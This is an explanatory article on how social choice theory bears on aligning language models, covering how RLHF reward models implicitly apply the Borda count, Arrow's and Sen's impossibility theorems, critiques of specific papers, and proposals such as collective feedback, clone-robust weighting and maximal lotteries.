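# Social choice theory and AI alignment: aggregating conflicting human judgments

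## How does AI training combine judgments that conflict?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions and values. A standard way to align language models, the systems behind chatbots, is to show people samples of what the model writes, ask which they prefer, and train the model to write more like those. People disagree about many of the samples, but the developer still ends up with one model. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision, has dealt with such problems since the economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951. After a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley on the theory's relevance to AI, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and Stuart Russell and nine coauthors set out a research agenda in *Social Choice Should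 Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They argued that developers who train on diverse feedback already combine preferences, but in a way that is opaque or flawed.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that asks its customers to choose between two AI responses to a student who wants help with college admissions. One response explains the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, and the other uses the space for something else. If 80 percent of the customers come from wealthier families, most of the feedback will go against the Pell Grant response. Neither group has made a mistake, but the information is only a small nuisance to the wealthier students, while it may determine whether the others can afford college.

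### From comparisons to a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with annotators, who judge AI outputs for use in training. In the simplest version, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

From these choices the developer fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a single numerical score. It usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 under which the chance of preferring response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

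P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give y an even chance of winning. If y leads by one point, it should win about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95 percent. The developer adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of a response y by a factor proportional to e^(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score and β sets how strongly scores affect probabilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when β is large, even a small gap between two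 scores can shift a great deal of probability. A slight distortion in the reward model can therefore greatly distort what users read.

The reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input, so training discards the annotators' identities. Siththaranjan and his co-authors call such missing information hidden context. In the college example, a population that splits 80 to 20 produces the same data as a single annotator who picks "something else" four times out of five. The Bradley–Terry model treats the split as noise around one shared opinion and scores the Pell Grant response about 1.4 points lower.

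### Twenty-three voters and three winners

This amounts to a majority vote when there are two responses, but once there are three, the choice of aggregation rule matters a great deal. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns individual preferences into a collective ranking or choice. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
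|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks options by how often voters prefer each one to the others. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. C has 6 first places and 13 second places, for 25 points. B gets 24 and A 20, so the collective ranking is C, B, A.

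Instant runoff first removes C, which has the fewest first-place votes (6, compared with 8 for A and 9 for B). Four of C's supporters move to A and two to B, so A beats B by 12 to 11. The ranking is A, B, C.

Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Here, majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10), and C to A (15 to 8), a pattern called a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, which leaves the ranking B, C, A.

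So with the same ballots, each option wins under one of the rules, and each rule has a sensible rationale. The trouble comes from the cycle, because whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred one of the others.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

RLHF also has to produce a ranking from such preferences, because its reward model gives each response a score, and the scores put the responses in order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this is the Borda ranking under three idealized conditions: comparisons are unlimited, every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and the reward model can give each response any score.

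Fix one prompt and let P(y ≻ z) now stand for the actual share of annotators who prefer y to z. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing the scores that minimize the loss

L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the score of y this first-order condition works out to

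Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z),

with both sums running over every other response z. The right-hand side is y's Borda count divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for y. Training therefore gets each response's total right, and the individual contests can come out wrong.

The order follows in one more step. Add one half to both sides, as if y had tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses, y included. This f is the same function for every response, and it rises as t rises. A response with a higher Borda count must then have a higher score, and the other way round. (If annotators agree too completely, the best-fitting scores run off to infinity. The proof covers that case by adding a small penalty on large scores.)

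For the 23 voters, the condition gives scores of about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. The reward model therefore ranks C above B, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer B. It predicts that 51 percent of the voters will choose C over B, but 43 percent do.

More data or a bigger network would not help here, because no scores can reproduce a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show why in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The differences between scores around the loop from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero. To match the voters, each difference would have to equal the logarithm of the odds in its contest, but for the 23 voters these logarithms add up to about 0.98.

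The mathematics is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so in 1957. All of them assumed that a single set of true strengths had generated the results. Lowell Bruce Anderson and co-authors stated the link to Borda count in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to annotators whose preferences actually differ. A developer can use the rule without having chosen it, and An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even to designers who mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

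### Which answers come out ahead

Borda count favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a color. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would put red on top even though blue is the favorite of three of the five people. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but there is a case for red if one assistant has to serve all five, since nobody ranks it last. The drawback is blandness. Halpern and colleagues cite the classic complaint that Borda count gives middling options an advantage over distinctive ones.

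Borda count can be called a consensus rule only with qualification. In the Pell Grant case there are only two responses and no compromise between them, so Borda count is the same as majority rule and the poorer students lose. The size of their loss does not affect the outcome, because comparisons record only which option is better (ordinal preferences) and not how much better it is (cardinal preferences). If the company had asked users to rate the usefulness of each response and averaged the ratings, the Pell Grant response would have won, since a large benefit to a few outweighs a slight inconvenience to many. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not treat averaging as the obvious remedy, however. It gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, and they warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

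No method can reliably tell from annotators' choices alone which response is better on average. Suppose response b is worth 3 points more than response a to half the annotators and 1 point less to the other half, so b is better on average. In a second population, b is worth 1 point more to half the annotators and 3 points less to the other half, so a is better on average. Both populations split 50–50 when asked to choose, so a method that uses only their choices will give the same answer for both and get one of them wrong.

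### Where the Borda result stops

A real reward model cannot set each response's score independently, because one network scores every response to every prompt, and changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, observe that a linear reward model, which adds up fixed features of a response with learned weights, cannot carry out Borda count. Halpern and colleagues also review a proof that such a model may violate unanimity, the condition that if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking does too. Borda count always respects unanimity, so the Borda theorem makes actual training look better than it is in this respect.

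Data preparation also affects the ranking, because many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Among the 23 voters, every option wins one contest, so the reward model would score A, B and C equally. In the example of the five people and their colors, blue wins both of its contests and comes first.

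In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked why RLHF does so well in practice if its voting rule can overturn majorities. Because labeling is expensive, they assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the recorded choices may form cycles. Every share P(y ≻ z) is then either 0 or 1, and on such data Borda and Copeland coincide. A response that wins all its contests gets the top score, and if the results of all the contests fit a single ranking, the scores reproduce it. Unanimity can still fail, because three labels that form a cycle lead to three equal scores even though the only label on each pair favors one response.

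In these theorems, the majority label for each pair is a single annotator's choice. If a separate random draw picks which of the 23 voters labels each pair, C wins both of its contests in 28 percent of the resulting datasets, B in 27 percent and A in 18 percent, and the three labels form a cycle in the rest. The reward model fits whichever labels it gets. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that they had each annotator rank between four and nine responses. When one person ranks the whole set, the "majority" ranking is that person's own. The analysis also takes one prompt at a time and doesn't cover what happens across prompts. If single annotators label thousands of similar prompts, their choices will split roughly as the population does, and a network that treats those prompts alike will probably fit the average split, so its ranking will again follow Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call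 the good behavior "largely incidental" and recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several annotators per pair.

### An experiment with two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested their account, in work from 2023 and 2024 on models that are small and old by today's standards. In an artificial setting, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number. An option above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average worth was still its number. The Borda count, however, drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45 as options cross 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average.

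For a more realistic test, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one half of it, annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves is not told which instruction the annotator followed. In the original data the prompts gave a clue, because those in the harmlessness half were mostly provocative. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

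The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response in 52.4 percent of the pairs. The model trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7 percent, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary prompts (49.5 percent correct). The model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in 25.1 percent of the pairs and identified helpful answers 68.2 percent of the time.

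Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data is making the labels conflict. The visible text accounted for a 0.89 share of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 with the two mixed. A second version of the method showed the same drop. The spread also lets responses be scored cautiously. When the researchers judged each response by the first percentile of its range, the better version preferred the harmful response in 13.4 percent of the pairs, with 66.2 percent accuracy on helpfulness. Without that caution, the new method preferred the harmful response in 32.1 percent of the pairs, which was worse than the ordinary method.

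This is good evidence that a single score can hide a conflict and that the conflict can still be detected. It is weaker evidence about disagreement between people. The conflict was between two instructions, a language model supplied half the labels, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the resulting scores.

Later research has mostly examined how much is lost when training hides conflicts between judgments. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, from 2026, gives the most reassuring answer. It proves that RLHF can come close to the best achievable average usefulness across a diverse population if the responses in the training data resemble what the model itself would write, and that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Average usefulness is one standard among several, and *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, also from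 2026, reaches a less reassuring result on the tests of social choice theory: the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point does not fix Borda count's failures on them. Dong and colleagues found that better networks can make the conflict harder to hide, because a reward model that picks up finer differences between responses also picks up more cycles. In their experiments, which included real preference data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

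Other researchers have changed the data they collect from annotators. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but two are enough, under mild conditions, to work out the whole mix of preferences.

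## Do the theorems of Arrow and Sen rule out an AI aligned with everyone?

Even if developers knew every annotator's complete ranking of the responses, they would still have to choose an aggregation rule. Arrow's theorem concerns that choice. It rests on five conditions, given here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014):

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
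- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks x against y the same way in two sets of rankings, the collective ranking orders x and y the same way in both.

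Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that works from rankings alone meets all five.

Idealized RLHF, which reproduces Borda count, violates independence. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C beat B by 25 points to 24. Suppose all the voters move A to the bottom of their rankings without changing how they rank B against C. B now gets 36 points and C gets 33. A reward model that had scored C about 0.06 above B would score B about 0.26 above C if trained on the new comparisons.

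Removing A also reverses the order, since B beats C by 13 to 10 when they are the only options. Arrow's condition covers only changes in people's rankings, not changes in the list of options, though Arrow blurred the two in his own example of a candidate who dies after the election. Both kinds of change matter to a developer, because a response that no user will ever see can affect which of two others the model learns to write.

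This is not obviously a defect. The encyclopedia cites Gerry Mackie's example of the 2000 American presidential election. Independence would require the ranking of Bush against Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant to the choice. But Iain McLean argues that rules without independence are highly vulnerable to manipulation. Among the 23 voters, for example, if two of the nine who rank B first falsely put C last, C drops to 23 points and B wins with 24.

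Arrow's theorem also allows good results on particular data, because its first condition requires a rule to handle every possible set of preferences. Suppose annotators disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are above or below it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such annotators, majority comparisons never cycle, and the winner is the median annotator's favorite. Majority rule then meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Disagreements about politics or religion may not follow this pattern, and a developer usually can't tell in advance whether they will.

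### How a unanimous preference can lose

Borda count satisfies unanimity, but a linear reward model, which applies the same feature weights to every response, may not. The proof in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* uses three pairs of nearly identical responses. Each response has two features, x and y. In the version below, two-thirds of the annotators judge a response by x + 3y, and the other third by −x.

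| Response | x | y | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| P2 | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Q2 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Everyone prefers R2 to R1. The fitted Bradley–Terry model, with weights of about 0.42 on x and 0.09 on y, prefers R1. (The published proof contains an incorrect weight vector. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the error can be corrected, and the weights 1 and 3 used here do so.)

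A model with weights in the ratio 1 to 3 would have been better, because it would put R2 above R1 and reproduce the majority's entire ranking. But training minimizes the total loss, and 12 of the 15 possible comparisons are between responses with different letters, whose features lie far apart. These comparisons largely determine the weights. The features of R1 and R2 are so close together that ranking the two in the wrong order adds only about 0.02 to the loss compared with scoring them equally, and ranking them correctly would worsen the fit elsewhere.

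Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, liken this to a budget. When annotators disagree, any large gap between scores contradicts some of them, so the loss keeps the gaps small. The limited separation that remains goes mostly to differences that are frequent or large in the comparison data. If each response had its own free score, the model could raise R2's alone, but the scores depend on shared weights, so changing R2's score changes all the others.

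Ge and colleagues prove that the failure occurs for a broad family of convex loss functions, not just with the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on majority labels makes the model follow a consistent majority ranking whenever its features allow one, but it does not prevent the failure. Any rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair, and has to output a linear reward model, violates unanimity in some case. Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top, taking responses in order of how many majority contests they win. It skips any placement that would contradict a unanimous preference or that no set of weights could produce. This rule satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency, provided that each annotator's own ranking fits some set of weights.

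A more flexible reward model can still reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their counterexamples require more responses as the model becomes more flexible. The one for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If the set of responses is fixed, a flexible enough model can give each response any score, which restores unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that transformers of fixed size, the kind of network behind language models, can fail in the same way, but nobody has proved this.

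They also found that linear reward models respect unanimity if the comparison data cover every direction of difference between responses equally and all the differences have the same length. Covering the directions equally is not enough on its own. Developers can aim for both conditions by reweighting comparisons or collecting more of the rare kinds, but real data will not be perfectly even.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead build the conditions into the fitting. Their program requires the preferred response to score higher in every unanimous pair, and in as many majority pairs as cycles allow. If the weights alone can't meet these requirements, the program adds a small correction to an individual response's score. A correction doesn't help with a response the model has never seen, so a second version also penalizes errors in the scores that the weights produce without corrections.

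They tested this on a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic of debate. Ordinary linear Bradley–Terry training reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous pairs and 22.71 percent of the other majority pairs. The weights from the new method reversed 0.44 percent and 1.72 percent. These figures measure how well each method fitted the pairs it was given, and the researchers did not train a language model. The improvement on the other majority pairs is larger in practice, because only about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, even though each group had only five people.

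With hundreds of annotators, unanimity would be rarer still. Halpern and colleagues defend the test as a minimum standard that every ordinary voting rule meets. Hollender and Kraiczy give it a more practical use by treating written principles as the voters. If a developer scores responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity means that one response is better on all three counts, which can easily happen. A reward model that scores the other response higher is plainly wrong.

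### From Arrow to "no unique voting rule"

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) makes the broadest claim about these theorems and AI. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that even if annotators perfectly represented a system's users, there would be "no unique voting rule" for aligning it democratically while treating annotators equally. Developers with similar annotators may therefore end up with different models, and outsiders cannot audit the result without knowing which rule each developer used. Mishra proposes that developers either disclose their rule in the model card, the document that describes a model, or all agree on one rule.

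Mishra states the theorem correctly, but this conclusion is a different claim. Arrow showed that no rule meets all five conditions. Many rules treat annotators equally, including Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs. The problem for auditors is that there are many such rules and they can give different results, as they did for the 23 voters.

In Mishra's example, 30 percent of annotators rank three options in the order 1, 2, 3; 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Mishra says that plurality chooses option 1 and majority rule chooses option 2, but this is the wrong way round. Option 2 wins under plurality, with 45 percent of first places. A runoff eliminates option 3, whose supporters move to option 1, and option 1 wins by 55 to 45. Head-to-head majorities give a cycle: 55 percent prefer 1 to 2, 75 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 percent prefer 3 to 1. Despite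 the error, the example still shows that different rules pick different winners.

The case for disclosure also holds, and it does not depend on Arrow's theorem. Disclosure has to include more than the name of a voting rule, since few developers will have chosen one. An auditor would want to know how many people judged each pair, whether the developer kept only the majority's choice, and where the competing responses came from, because these details determine which rule the reward model approximates. A common rule would make models easier to compare, but Arrow's theorem does not help in choosing one.

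### Sen's theorem and the missing conflict

For the stronger claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, Mishra uses a theorem about individual rights from the economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen proved that no rule for choosing among options can meet all of three conditions. First, the rule must work for any set of preferences. Second, it must never choose an option if there is another that everyone prefers. Third, at least two people must each have a protected pair of options that differ only in something private to that person, such as the color of their walls. If that person prefers one option in the pair to the other, the rule may not choose the other. The result doesn't rely on independence, and the rule need not produce a full ranking.

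Sen's example, as retold in Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more for Prude to be made to read it. Prude gets to choose between reading the book and nobody reading it, which rules out Prude reading it. Lewd gets to choose between reading it and nobody reading it, which rules out nobody reading it. That leaves Lewd reading it, but both of them would rather Prude did.

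Mishra recasts this with two annotators and three possible outputs about a political party, X: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Respecting both annotators' rights does not lead to a contradiction with these rankings, although Mishra says it does. The rights put output 3 above output 1, and output 2 above output 3. The only preference A and B share is for 3 over 1, which agrees with the rights. Nothing rules out output 2, so a rule can choose it and satisfy every condition.

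The contradiction appears if B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, as Lewd does in Sen's example. A's right to decide between 1 and 3 rules out output 1. B's right to decide between 2 and 3 rules out output 3. Both prefer 1 to 2, so unanimity rules out output 2, and no output is left.

But the corrected numbers no longer fit the story, because Mishra's B objects to calling the party fascist and would hardly rank that statement first. The rights are also a problem, since Sen's theorem needs options that describe what happens to each person separately. If one model gives everyone the same answer about a party, the choice between two answers is not private to A or B in the way that the color of a wall is.

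Mishra concludes that any AI trained by RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension," which would go too far even with a sound example. Sen proved that any rule that respects unanimity and promises rights to two or more people must break a promise for some set of preferences. Other sets cause no trouble, including the rankings printed in Mishra's paper. If all users wanted the same answers, one model could suit them all.

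Sen's theorem has little relevance to ordinary RLHF, which includes no individual rights. A large enough majority of annotators can outvote a user even on matters that concern only that user. The theorem becomes relevant if a developer tries to fix this by giving each user protected choices. The developer then cannot guarantee, for every possible set of user preferences, that the system will both respect those choices and follow every unanimous preference.

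Mishra's last proposal is to give up on universal alignment and align models narrowly, to particular tasks or groups of users. This helps if the members of a group want similar things, because preferences that cause conflict are then less likely. But the theorems also apply within a group, and Sen's requires only two people. A model for one school or religious community would have the same problem wherever the members differ.

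### When each user gets a different answer

A chatbot can give different users different answers, and this changes the problem more than better voting would. Each option is now a list of answers, one for each user. Suppose that users care only about the answers they get. The developer can then give each user their favorite answer without a vote. This respects everyone's rights, and it also respects unanimity because nobody could prefer a list that gave them a different answer.

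This does not refute Sen, whose first condition requires a rule to handle all preferences, including those about other people. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* lists restricting the allowed preferences as one of the standard ways out of the paradox. The restriction is reasonable when people's preferences actually satisfy it. Arrow made a similar point, that a rule for people who care only about their own consumption need not cover preferences they will never have.

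People do care about what a chatbot tells others. Suppose an assistant can add sharp political commentary to the news for two users, A and B. A would prefer that nobody saw it, but would rather read it than have B read it, because B might believe it. B enjoys the commentary, but would enjoy knowing that A had to read it even more. The commentary can go to A alone (1), to B alone (2), or to nobody (3). A ranks these 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 1, 2, 3, so Sen's conflict returns even though every user gets a separate answer.

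Unlike Sen's single copy of a book, the commentary could go to both users at once. That would be B's favorite outcome, but it would violate A's right to go without the commentary. If the assistant lets both users choose for themselves, only B gets the commentary, although both would prefer that only A get it.

Many people would accept that outcome without regret, because they think A has no business managing what B reads and B has no business annoying A. On this view, we should drop the unanimity condition, at least where the shared preference rests on meddling. Sen also argued that a moral judgment need not always follow even unanimous preferences.

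But not all preferences about other people's answers are meddlesome. A parent may object to what a chatbot tells a child, and most people would object if it helped a stranger build a weapon. Even answers that harm nobody else can be a matter of public concern. Halpern and colleagues note the risk that personalized models will narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, which has led to calls for limits on personalization. Such limits override some users' choices about their own answers, so somebody has to decide which choices are private, and users may disagree about that too.

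## What do Conitzer, Russell and their co-authors propose?

People who share an AI system have to make at least some decisions about it together, and somebody has to choose a rule for making them. Mishra saw Arrow's theorem as a barrier to this, but Conitzer and colleagues see it as a reason to choose the rule openly. They take the theorem to mean that a rule has to give up strict independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that many usable rules remain once it does.

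The twelve authors include computer scientists, four people from philosophy departments and a mathematician, William Zwicker. Nathan Lambert and Hailey Schoelkopf worked at organizations that build open language models, and Jobst Heitzig worked at a climate research institute. Their position paper sets out questions and possible designs, without experiments.

Conitzer, Russell and their co-authors expect a system built as they propose to be fairer, because more people have a say, and easier for the public to accept. They also expect more accurate feedback on questions of fact. If three annotators are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right 78 percent of the time. Voting will not correct a misconception they all share, so the gain in accuracy depends on whom the developer asks.

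Developers have mostly hired annotators through crowdwork platforms and outsourcing firms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest sampling the affected population, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect or appoint representatives. The developer must also decide what kind of feedback to ask for. Good feedback is natural to give, reveals what people value, and comes in a form that training can use. Written comments are natural and revealing, but were hard to train on in 2024. Sorting responses alphabetically would be easy and usable in training, but would reveal nothing about people's values. People could vote on single responses or on a mix of responses. A mix may be fairer on a controversial question where any one answer leaves something out.

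### Where the vote could take place

Conitzer, Russell and their co-authors start from a version of RLHF in which one annotator ranks several responses to a prompt and the reward model learns from that ranking. They propose "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback," which adds an explicit aggregation step. In its simpler form, a jury replaces the single annotator, the developer chooses a rule to combine the jury's rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. If the 23 voters of the earlier example were the jury, the developer would have to choose between Borda count (which puts C first), instant runoff (A) and ranked pairs (B). Each of these rules produces a ranking without cycles, which a flexible enough reward model can reproduce. The drawback is that a jury of 23 has to produce 23 rankings for every prompt.

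The other form combines judgments after a model has learned to predict them. The model estimates how a person would rate a response, given some facts about that person. The developer then creates a sample of profiles that matches the affected population, predicts a rating for each, and combines the ratings into one score. This can correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators and account for how much people care. Suppose that in the college example, the wealthier students would rate the Pell Grant response 5 and the alternative 6, while the poorer students would rate them 10 and 2. If 80% of the students are wealthier, the Pell Grant response has the higher average rating, 6 to 5.2, but the alternative has the higher median, 6 to 5.

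The predictions may be wrong. A model that infers someone's opinion from a few facts about them may repeat a stereotype, and one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

A more radical proposal replaces reinforcement learning with a simulated vote each time a user asks something. The system writes many candidate answers, predicts how a representative set of people would rate them, and returns the winner. With 20 candidates and 100 simulated voters, every question would require 2,000 predicted ratings. But the developer could change the voting rule without retraining the language model. The vote could also pick several winners, and the system would present them as a list of typical answers.

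In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du build the choice of voting rule into the loss function that the reward model minimizes. They designed one loss to match the Copeland rule. It levels off as the gap between two scores grows, so a decisive win counts for little more than a narrow one. Another approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Their experiments use only synthetic data, but the method needs no jury and would fit into existing training.

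### Two floors of one restaurant

Conitzer and colleagues use a vote on where to eat to show how the list of options can distort the result. In a group of diners, 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 percent an Indian one. Then someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, each floor gets 26 percent and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent.

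The two floors are clones, options so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. Paraphrases of a chatbot's answer are much the same, and they too can change which option wins under Borda count. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer answer B to answer A, 80 percent prefer A to C, and 70 percent prefer B to C. Adding up each answer's shares gives 1.3 for B and 1.2 for A, so idealized RLHF scores B higher. If the sample includes three versions of C instead of one, the totals become 2.7 for B and 2.8 for A, so A scores higher although no annotator's opinion has changed.

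Ariel Procaccia and co-authors, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), proved that standard reward learning has this weakness and proposed weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other candidate. Three paraphrases then share roughly the weight that one would have had. If A, B and C started with equal weights, B stays ahead. In an experiment with neural networks, near-clones affected the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

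Halpern and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on a good measure of similarity. The proof also assumes that people's preferences differ only slightly between similar responses. If the developer measures similarity by wording, "safe with alcohol" and "unsafe with alcohol" count as near-clones, and the assumption fails.

### Annotators who exaggerate

Annotators can also distort the result deliberately. Suppose three of them rate a response on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first annotator reports 0 instead of 3, the average drops to 4, which is closer to that annotator's honest rating. The median is 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues note that annotators can never gain by lying under the median, provided that each only wants the result to be close to their own rating. But the median also ignores how extreme an honest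 rating is, which is why it failed the poorer students in the college example.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more options, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. This problem can be avoided in special settings. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of a response. Under that assumption, no one gains by lying if people vote separately on each choice the system will face and the vote records only which side they favor. Lying also brings no gain under random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows that person's preferences. The researchers show that a single compromise model can give everyone the same expected benefit as this lottery.

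Paid annotators may have little reason to lie about most prompts. Public consultations are more vulnerable to manipulation because activists care about the outcome and someone with several accounts can vote several times.

### Who, or what, gets a vote

Like Hollender and Kraiczy, Conitzer and colleagues consider treating written principles as voters. A system would learn to rate responses by each principle separately and then combine the ratings. A related problem arises when people judge a response by more than one standard. Suppose three annotators agree that a chatbot should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One thinks a particular answer is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and the third thinks it is both safe and helpful. Two of the three find the answer safe and two find it helpful, but two oppose giving it. The developer has to decide whether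 to count votes on each standard or on whether to give the answer.

Votes do not all have to count equally. A developer might give more weight to experienced annotators, or less to those who are influenced by one another, though this would depart from a basic democratic norm. Groups with very different values could also have separate systems, just as diners who disagree can go to two restaurants. Conitzer, Russell and their co-authors are wary of this because it may divide people unnecessarily and the systems may conflict. Separate systems also would not help a government that needs one system for all its citizens.

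### A lottery instead of a winner

A maximal lottery resolves majority cycles by choosing the winner at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. For the 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. In a three-way cycle like this, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B wins 64 percent of the time, A 27 percent, and C, the Borda count winner, 9 percent.

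Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is designed to find such a lottery. A network learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer, instead of giving each response a score. The language model then trains against an opponent, and each side is rewarded for producing the response that people would choose. The goal is to reach a point where neither side can do better by changing its mix of responses.

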